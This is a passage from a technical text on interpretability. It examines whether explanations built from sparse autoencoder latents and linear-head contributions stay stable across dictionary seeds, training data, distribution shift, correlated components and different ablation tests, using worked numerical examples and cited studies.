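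In practice the new latents are rarely identical. Paulo and Belrose note that a larger SAE may replace one latent of a smaller SAE with several more specific ones. Suppose each of the four latents is active in a different quarter of the images and contributes the full 2.4 when active. An explanation of a single image would list one of them. But each would average only 0.6 over the class, so a cut-off of 0.8 would remove all four from the class summary.

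We can avoid this by adding up the contributions of related latents before applying the selection rule. For a group $G$ of latents, the total is

$$\sum_{j\in G} f_j\,(w_c\cdot d_j) = w_c\cdot\Big(\sum_{j\in G} f_j\,d_j\Big)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the vector that the group reconstructs, not on how many latents the group contains. Grouping the four identical latents restores the contribution of 2.4 and the original selections.

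Deciding which latents belong together is difficult. Grouping latents that are active on the same images would work for the four identical ones but not for the four specific ones, which are never active together. Grouping latents with similar directions could catch both cases, but it requires another cut-off, for similarity. Large positive and negative contributions can also cancel within a group, so reporting the positive and negative totals separately is safer.

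### Another seed or more data for the dictionary

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. They shared only 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

Overlap was lower when dictionaries were larger or allowed more latents to be active at once, and higher with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on the size of the activations agreed more closely than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared on GPT-2, but they used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. The 42 percent figure therefore does not apply to every SAE.

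These percentages describe directions in a dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose did not measure contributions to any output. If sharing were unrelated to contribution, about four of the ten latents in a list would have a counterpart in the other dictionary, and the expected Jaccard overlap between the two top tens would be at most about 0.27. The actual overlap may be higher, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction in language models, while the unstable ones each have little effect.

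However, matched components can differ in their contributions. In the worked example, components 2 and 3 are separate neurons that contribute 2.4 and 1.0 to A. Suppose another dictionary describes the same two activations with one direction for their sum and one for their difference, each at 45 degrees to the neurons. The amounts along these directions are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, and their contributions to A are 3.25 and 0.15. The total is still 3.4, and there is no residual.

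Because of the signs, the matching pairs component 2 with the difference and component 3 with the sum. Both pairs have a cosine of 0.71, just enough to count as shared. But component 2 contributes 2.4 while its match in the other dictionary contributes 0.15, and component 3 contributes 1.0 while its match contributes 3.25. With a cut-off of 0.8, component 2's match drops out of the list. We therefore have to compare contributions as well as directions to know whether an explanation is stable.

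The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors from a language model and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's criteria for counting a latent as shared. The table gives their results for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input.

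| Training vectors | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Both cosines also at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The reconstructions from the smaller datasets preserved the model's next-word predictions almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the latents have stabilized. Agreement on a latent's partner is also not enough to show that the two latents represent the same thing. In one pair with a moderate cosine, the automatic descriptions mentioned medical topics for the first latent and mathematical expressions for the second.

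Training on more data may not make the dictionaries agree either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on smaller and larger datasets will converge, but only if all the best solutions contain the same latents and training finds one of them. If several different dictionaries are equally good, adding data does not determine which one training finds.

Another approach is to limit which dictionaries the SAE can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) do this for vision models in *Archetypal SAE* by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This ties the dictionary to the data but rules out some directions that might describe the activations better. For instance, if every picture with snow also showed at least as much forest, no average of those activations could represent snow without forest. The constraint can improve stability but also lead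 to a larger residual or less specific latents, so the residual and the specificity of the latents both need checking.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A dictionary may also meet inputs unlike those it learned from, such as drawings when it learned from photographs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, analyse this problem for language models. They compare the few directions in which the dictionary is strongest with the same number of directions in which the new activations are strongest. If $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ are the projections onto these two subspaces, the distance between them is

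$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lim and colleagues call $\Delta$ the faithfulness gap, although it measures alignment and not the effect of altering a component. They prove that the extra reconstruction error from using the dictionary's subspace lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$.

We can calculate the extra error exactly for a single direction in a plane. Suppose the new activations have a mean square of 9 along their strongest direction and 1 at right angles to it. Projecting them onto that direction leaves a mean squared error of 1. If the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees off, the error is 3.

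To repair the mismatch, Lim and colleagues rotate the dictionary towards the new activations and then refit its directions. The encoder stays fixed, so each input activates the same latents with the same strength as before. But contributions also depend on the decoder directions, so the set of latents selected by contribution may change. In the earlier two-latent dictionary, latent 1 had direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) and activation 5. Rotating that direction to (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) would lower the latent's contribution to B from 4.7 to 3.7, but its contribution to A only from 6.4 to 6.2.

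### Correlated components and retrained heads

Even if the components stay the same, retraining the head can move weight between those that carry the same information. For example, the sixth component from the discussion of Shapley values always has the same activation as component 2. Three retrained heads could divide a total weight of 0.8 for A differently: one gives it all to component 2, another gives it all to component 6, and the third gives each 0.4. If each head divides its weights for B and C in the same proportions as for A, all three compute the same logits for every image and so have the same accuracy.

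Components 2 and 6 contribute 2.4 and 0 with the first head, 0 and 2.4 with the second, and 1.2 each with the third. A cut-off of 1.5 therefore selects component 2, component 6 and neither, respectively. Their combined contribution is again stable, at 2.4 with all three heads.

Accuracy does not distinguish these heads, but the training penalty can. The squared weights for A sum to 0.64 if one component has all the weight and to 0.32 if the two share it equally, so a penalty on squared weights favours an equal split. The absolute weights sum to 0.8 in all three cases, so a penalty on them favours none of the heads. If the two components are nearly identical, chance variation in the training sample may then determine which one the head uses. The elastic net that Wong and colleagues used to fit sparse heads combines both penalties, so how the weight is divided also depends on the balance between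 them.

Ordinary least squares shows how large this effect can be for components that are correlated but not identical. If two components have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference between their weights is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$ times that of the sum, which is about 10 times at a correlation of 0.98. The pair's total weight would therefore vary much less between training samples than the way it is divided. This happens in both least squares and a softmax classifier because moving weight between two such components hardly changes the predictions.

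Shapley values do not remove redundant components, as Zheng and Raskutti (2026) show in *MinShap*. In their example, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. Once we know $X_3$, the other two add nothing to a prediction of the outcome. Their Shapley values are still 1/3 for $X_1$ and 5/6 for $X_2$, compared with 11/6 for $X_3$, because each can improve the prediction when it is added before $X_3$.

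Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over all orders with the minimum, so a variable scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one order. This rule keeps only $X_3$. But exact duplicates, such as components 2 and 6, both score zero, so the list omits the information they share. Like a knockoff test, the rule can leave out a component with a large contribution.

### Can different lists be equally valid?

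Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. If so, two dictionaries can produce different lists without either being wrong. For example, the sum and difference of components 2 and 3 account for exactly the same part of the logit as the neurons do. If we only want to account for the total correctly, we have no reason to prefer either list.

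There is some evidence that real SAEs trained from different seeds differ partly because their latents point in different directions within the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur from seed to seed. Li compared two seeds' attribution graphs, which record how latents at one layer affect those at the next. He reconstructed much more of one seed's graph by combining several latents of the other seed (a score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect) than by pairing latents one to one (0.22).

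Much of the remaining disagreement came from the cut-off. When Li compared only the part of the graph that involved one seed's selected latents, combinations drawn from all of the other seed's latents scored 0.85, while those drawn from only its selected latents scored 0.47. Adding back the tenth of the unselected latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73 percent of this drop, whereas adding back a random tenth recovered 11 percent. Although these scores describe connections between layers of a language model, not class logits, they suggest that an explanation should mention the components that only just missed the cut-off.

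Still, the argument for equal validity holds only if the two dictionaries account for the same part of the logit. If one dictionary leaves more of the logit in the residual, its list is less complete. Two lists that account for a logit equally well may also not be equally useful for other purposes. With one seed, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest match from the other seed had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with this latent and responded to single characters or groups of characters inside words. If a classifier's dictionary similarly lacked a latent for bird feeders, people inspecting its components for spurious features could miss the feeder, even if its effect on the logit was spread over other latents on the list.

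A researcher can test how much the selection depends on the dictionary by training several dictionaries and repeating the selection with each. Components with counterparts in every resulting list are the safest basis for a claim about what the network generally uses. Someone searching for spurious features needs to look at every component that appears in any list. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by pooling latents from different seeds, without losing explained variance. But even several dictionaries may miss some components. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

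## Does the model's output depend on the components that were selected?

Because the head is linear, setting components to zero lowers a single logit by exactly the sum of their contributions to it.

Fel and colleagues compared importance scores on three tests of faithfulness. A deletion test removes the components from the highest score to the lowest and records how fast the logit falls. An insertion test starts with every component removed and restores them in the same order. The third test, μFidelity, removes random groups of components and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of the group's scores. When the components come from a decomposition of the penultimate layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE reach the best possible result on all three tests.

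The first three of these scores equal the contribution at a linear head. RISE keeps a random subset of the components in each run and scores a component by the average logit over the runs that kept it. If each run keeps about half of the components, that average is the constant, plus half the sum of all contributions, plus half the component's own contribution. RISE therefore ranks the components in the same order as their contributions, but it needs many runs.

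Deleting the $m$ components with the largest contributions lowers the logit the most, because those contributions have the largest sum. This is the same argument used earlier for the smallest sufficient set with two classes. It assumes that only linear steps lie between the components and the logit, and that the test uses the same baseline and measures the same output as the score. Ranking components by their contribution to A's logit may not be the best way to reduce A's lead over B.

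### Sufficient and necessary sets

Even a perfect ranking does not show whether the prediction depends on the components above the cut-off. The table shows the logits recomputed after changing some of the components in the worked example.

| Change | A | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.0 | A |
| Keep only 1, set the rest to 0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | B |
| Keep only 1 and 2, set the rest to 0 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 | A |
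| Set 1 to 0 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | A |
| Set 2 to 0 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.5 | B |
| Set 1 and 2 to 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| Set 2 to its mean of 1 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 | A |
| Set all five to their means | 5.05 | 4.55 | 1.55 | A |

Components 1 and 2, the prediction-preserving prefix, are sufficient for the network to predict A. They are not necessary, because components 3, 4 and 5 are also sufficient on their own. A set is necessary exactly when the remaining components are not sufficient. Checking that a set of components reproduces the prediction does not show what the network would predict without them.

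Component 1 ranks first but is neither sufficient nor necessary for the model to output A. When only component 1 is kept, the model outputs B, and removing it raises A's lead over B from 1.9 to 2.3. Component 2 is necessary, since removing it alone changes the output to B. Removing both components leaves the output at A, because removing component 1 lowers B's logit more than A's, so A leads again. A researcher who removes a whole list of components at once can therefore miss one that decides the output.

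Both tests also leave out how close the result is. Removing components 1 and 2 lowers A's probability from 86 percent to 40, although A is still the predicted label. The logits after each ablation show this drop, which is lost if the result is reported only as "not necessary".

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Component 2 is necessary under zero ablation, which shows what the head would predict if the component were inactive. It is not necessary under mean ablation, which shows what the head would predict if the component were only as active as in an average image.

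Mean ablation can make a sufficiency test misleading. In the example, the model predicts A even when all five components are set to their average activations, so the empty set is sufficient for A under mean ablation. Component 1 alone also passes, with logits of 5.55 for A and 5.10 for B, although it fails under zero ablation. A sufficiency test therefore needs a control run in which every component has its replacement value. Under zero ablation, only the constants remain in that run, so the model predicts the class with the largest constant.

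Either kind of replacement can create a vector unlike any the network produces. If components 1 and 2 both respond to fur, for example, there may be no photograph that activates only one of them. The head's sum is still correct for a vector with only one of them active, but such a vector may never occur. The problem is worse in earlier layers, because the unusual vector then passes through non-linear operations. The output may then change because the vector is unusual rather than because information is missing.

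Reconstructing activations from a decomposition can move them away from real ones even before a deletion test removes any components. Fel and colleagues measured the distance from reconstructed activations to the nearest real activation. For EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, the distance was 2.44 with principal component analysis, 1.98 with non-negative factorization and 1.76 with clustering. For ResNet-50, it was 0.36 with principal component analysis and 0.29 with the other two methods. The scales differ between the networks, so the distances are comparable only within each network. A deletion test that discards the residual starts from these reconstructed activations and moves further from real ones with each component it removes.

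### What deletion and insertion curves miss

The result of a deletion test also depends on which output we record. In the next table, we remove the components of the worked example in two orders: by contribution to A's logit (1, 2, 3, 5, 4) and by contribution to A's margin over B (2, 3, 5, 1, 4).

| Number removed | A's logit, first order | Lead over B, first order | A's logit, second order | Lead over B, second order |
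|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 3.5 | −1.3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the five steps, A's logit averages 0.84 in the first order and 2.44 in the second. The first order therefore scores better on a deletion test of the logit, as the theorem implies. But the second order changes the prediction at the first step, while the first order doesn't change it until the third.

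High scores can also come from something other than the model's usual computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) showed this for pixels by optimising the insertion curve directly, using an unconstrained search for the pixels that restored the class probability fastest. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this method reached an insertion score of 0.849, while the best of the older methods tested reached 0.566. The same explanations had a deletion score of 0.207, which was worse than that of any older method tested.

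The maps from the unconstrained optimisation looked like noise, and the rate of spurious attributions on blank images was 92 to 98 percent. The network's internal activations also moved about six times as far from their original values as they did with a constrained version, which blocks optimisation steps that would push them away from those values. The constrained variants had insertion scores of 0.561 to 0.626 and at most 0.4 percent spurious attributions on blank images. Zhang and Mcmillan conclude that the unconstrained pixels reached the right class through different feature detectors. Their evidence is indirect, since they treat similar activations as a sign of the same computation. Still, the high rate of spurious attributions on blank images makes it very unlikely that the unconstrained maps describe the image's content.

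Such rerouting cannot happen in the head, since each component has one fixed weight per class. But an explanation can still restore the label using evidence that contributed little to the original sum, as component 5 does.

### Deleting latents inside an image classifier

FaCT, the network built so that contributions add up at every layer, can be used for a deletion test at layers where removing a latent does not necessarily lower the logit by the amount of its contribution. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran this test on 50 random ImageNet classes, with eight test images each. They ranked the same latents by contribution and by older importance measures, including the gradient and Sobol indices (estimates of how much of the output's variation comes from each component). After each deletion, they recorded the top logit and the accuracy.

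The contributions gave the steepest fall in both, for DenseNet-121 as well as ResNet-50, and the advantage was larger in earlier layers. Part of the advantage over the Sobol indices may come from limits on computation. CRAFT, which introduced these indices for concepts, uses 32 sampling designs for a few concepts per class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 8,192 or more latents, and the computation required limited them to four designs.

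In the second of DenseNet's four blocks, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The few latents that are active in every image caused this. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues repeated the test at early layers without deleting these latents, the collapse disappeared, and ranking latents by contribution still gave the steepest fall in accuracy.

The second run is more informative, because a latent that contributes to every decision may be necessary for all of them without explaining why a particular image received its label. If these latents store the average activation, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect, deleting them resembles deleting a constant from the network. Mean ablation would then have distinguished them from the other latents, since replacing a nearly constant activation with its average changes little.

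### Blurring the image and suppressing the latent

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compares changing the picture with changing a latent directly. The classifier is a ConvNeXt network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy, and the SAE decomposes its last feature maps, which form a 7-by-7 grid. The paper's author, Deepshik Sharma, chose eight latents whose most active patches showed recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, and used the 50 test patches that activated each latent most.

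He first blurred the patch, or the 3-by-3 block of patches around it, and compared the effect with that of blurring a random place in the same picture. He then set the latent to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions. The figures for the latents are differences from a run with the full SAE reconstruction, so they exclude the effect of reconstruction error.

| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's logit | Fall in its margin | Predictions changed |
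|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3-by-3 block | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3-by-3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

The latents mark parts of the image that matter to the output, but each latent carries very little of the evidence there. Removing one latent everywhere lowers the output by 0.098, about 2 percent of the drop from blurring the larger block. The blur lowers many latents together because it removes all the information the network could use from up to 18 percent of the image.

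The two tests also rank the eight latents differently, with a rank correlation of −0.07 between the falls in the logit. The latent for flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wings, had the largest fall when Sharma blurred the block (5.846) and the smallest when he suppressed the latent (0.012), so blurring alone would have made it seem the most important.

Some of the numbers are small because the network averages the 49 positions before it classifies. Removing a latent at one position therefore changes the average by only 1/49 of its activation there. The comparison with random latents is easy to pass, because a random latent is probably inactive in most pictures, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing.

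The larger limitation for selection by contribution is that Sharma took the 100 latents with the strongest activations and picked eight that were varied and easy to interpret. Latents with the largest contributions to the correct class might have had much larger effects. Sharma also removed the latents one at a time, and suggests removing groups of related latents instead. The four identical latents that replaced component 2 show why. Removing one lowers A's logit by 0.6 and doesn't change the prediction, while removing all four changes it to B.

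In *SALVE*, Flovik reports the opposite outcome for ten easily distinguished classes, using an SAE trained on the features of ResNet-18 and selecting the latent with the highest average activation for each class. Suppressing the "church" latent cut the accuracy on churches to near zero and hardly affected the other classes. A single latent dominates each class in this network, so less other evidence remains to support the prediction when that latent is suppressed.

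The intervention was also stronger than setting a latent to zero. Flovik multiplied each weight of the head by

$$\max(0,\ 1-\alpha|d_j|)$$

where $d_j$ is the entry for neuron $j$ in the latent's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A large $\alpha$ silences every neuron that the latent uses, including whatever other latents add to those neurons. Shifting the activations along the latent's direction had much the same effect on accuracy, so the weight edit is not the only way to get this result, but such a shift can also remove more than the latent supplied.

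Flovik found a second latent, for towers, that responded to both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but barely changed it on churches. He suggests this is because churches have other cues, such as steeples and stained glass. A component can therefore be active for two classes but necessary for only one.

### Scores against interventions in language models

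Two 2026 studies compared the scores of SAE latents with the latents' measured effects in language models. Both studies involve probes, which are separate models fitted to the activations, so the findings do not apply directly to the weights of a classifier's own head.

Xie and Al-Moubayed computed how much GPT-2's latents contributed to a probe for the sentiment of film reviews. They then raised 116 latents in GPT-2, one at a time, and recorded how the difference between GPT-2's next-word logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed. For the linear probe, a latent's average contribution had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of this change and −0.05 with its signed value. The probe's weight alone had correlations of 0.10 with the size and 0.41 with the signed value.

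The weight predicted the direction better than the contribution did, probably because the contributions were averaged. A latent's average contribution was its weight times the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so that difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. Multiplying the weight by the difference therefore makes the sign of the average contribution mostly random too.

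Contributions within single sentences avoid this problem, but they did not do well either. Among latents active in a sentence, a latent's contribution to the linear probe had an average correlation of 0.20 with the size of the effect of setting that latent to zero, and 0.14 with the direction of the effect. The scores measure contributions to the probe, but the test measured effects on GPT-2, which passes the latents through further layers and may use them differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the scores carry any information about the language model. This mismatch does not arise when the model's own head computes the class logit.

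Guo and colleagues compared how well a probe and the model's own gradient predict the effect of removing a latent, in four pairs of language model and SAE. The probe regresses the model's output on one latent's activation across prompts, and its slope gives the prediction. Among removals that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below 50 percent partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It reads only the last position in the prompt, where many of the latents are never active, so it predicts zero for them.

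They divide the gap between the two predictions into three terms:

$$\text{probe} - \text{gradient} = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ compares the regression slope across prompts with the model's average local slope. The term $c$ arises when other activations vary with the latent across prompts but stay fixed during the intervention. The term $e$ arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it vary together.

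At a linear head, the slope is the same everywhere, so $s$ and $e$ are zero and only $c$ remains. The sixth component from the discussion of Shapley values, a copy of component 2 with zero weight for A, gives an example of $c$. If the other components vary independently of these two, a probe that regresses A's logit on component 6 has a slope of 0.8 and predicts that the logit will fall by 2.4 when component 6 is removed, but the actual fall is zero. More data from the same images would not correct the probe, because the two components are always equal in those images.

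The gradient also has limits. When Guo and colleagues shifted the activations along a latent's direction by an amount close to the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect for nearly all latents. When the shift was five times as large, the measured effect per unit of shift differed from the gradient by more than half for most latents. In 28 comparisons at the smaller size, the gradient identified the latent with the largest effect 16 times, compared with three times for a statistical importance test and once for the probe's slope.

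### Certifying the whole reconstruction

All these tests change individual components. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask instead whether an SAE's latents, taken together, preserve a language model's predictions. They measure the prediction loss on a sample of texts after swapping a layer's activations for the SAE's reconstruction, and use it to bound the original model's expected loss $L$:

$$L \le \hat L_{\text{SAE}} + \hat\varepsilon + D\,\hat\eta + \text{an allowance for sampling error}$$

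$\hat L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss measured when the reconstruction uses only latents that appeared in an earlier calibration sample. $\hat\varepsilon$ is the average difference that the full reconstruction makes to the loss, and $\hat\eta$ is the share of texts that need a latent absent from the calibration sample. $D$ is the largest possible difference in loss, which is finite because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction equally with a uniform guess.

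The certificate counts as informative if the bound is below the loss from uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. With 10,000 texts, the bound at layer 30 was 7.92 bits. A stricter version, which allows for every possible set of latents of the same size, gave 13.74 bits. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, using more texts could not make the certificate informative, because the measured terms alone exceed the loss from uniform guessing.

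The limit is easy to meet. With 450,000 texts, layer 20 passes even the stricter version, although the altered model's top prediction matched the original's only 36 percent of the time. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the equivalent limit would be 9.97 bits, and a network that gave the correct class a 1 percent probability for every image would pass with 6.64 bits. Bounding the model's loss directly also gives a tighter result (5.50 bits at layer 30), because that bound does not involve the SAE.

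Passing this test is a minimum requirement for a dictionary and gives no information about individual latents, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state. Failing it is more informative, because contributions computed from the reconstruction may then describe a model that behaves quite differently from the original.

### When later layers compensate

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind removed the output of single attention layers from a language model and found that a later attention layer often compensated for part of the missing contribution. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late layers normally lower the logit of the most likely word, but lower it less after the removal. The model was trained without dropout, which switches units off at random and would have encouraged it to learn to compensate for missing parts.

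In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour for individual attention heads in several families of language models. The repair was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt. They traced part of it to the final normalisation, which divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a component reduces that size, so the division leaves the remaining components larger than before.

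We can see this in the worked example by adding a step that rescales the feature vector to its original length of 5.57 before the head. Removing component 1 reduces the length to 3.87, so the step multiplies the remaining activations by 1.44. A's logit then falls from 7.5 to 5.0 instead of 3.5, so rescaling restores 1.5 of the 4.0 that component 1 contributed.

A later layer can also replace a missing signal. Suppose an earlier component supplies all of component 2's activation of 3, and a backup unit raises that activation to 2 whenever the earlier signal is absent. Removing the earlier component then leaves logits of 6.7 for A and 5.5 for B, so the prediction stays A. Setting component 2 itself to zero changes the prediction to B. The small effect of removing the earlier component shows that the network could do without it, not that it went unused on the original image.

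Compensation can therefore occur only when a component has layers after it. If an activation enters the linear head after the last normalisation, no later step can compensate for its removal. ConvNeXt, however, normalises the averaged features before its head, so the falls in the aircraft study may not exactly equal the latents' contributions.

Later layers can also amplify a disturbance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked reconstruction error through the layers of Llama-3-8B. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while those introduced at layers 24 to 30 hardly grew. In GPT-2 Small, the quality of the certificate depended much less on the layer. The effect of removing a component in an early layer can therefore be smaller or larger than the component's contribution in the undisturbed network, and one cannot tell which from the size of the effect alone.

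### How far exact addition goes

The contributions are enough to support a claim about the head. For example, "Component 2 contributed 2.4 to A's logit of 7.5, and without it the head would have chosen B" is true by arithmetic, so no test on new images could overturn it. Such a claim needs a stated baseline and, for a decomposition, the residual. SpuFix relies on this kind of claim because it corrects predictions by subtracting contributions at the head.

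A claim such as "the network chose A because it saw the pattern behind component 2" concerns the whole computation from the image to the head. The head's arithmetic alone cannot support it, because changing the image rarely changes only one component. Suppose that erasing the pattern lowers component 2 from 3 to 0 and component 1 from 4 to 1, because both respond to it. The logits become 2.1 for A, 2.0 for B and 0.9 for C, so the network still predicts A, whereas setting only component 2 to zero at the head gave B.

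To support the wider claim, a researcher has to edit the image or an earlier layer and record both the component's activation and the logits. The generated photographs of crabs with more or less sand were a test of this kind. If the logit changes but the component's activation does not, the evidence reached the head through other components. If both change, the researcher can compare the component's contribution before and after the edit to see how much of the logit change passed through it.
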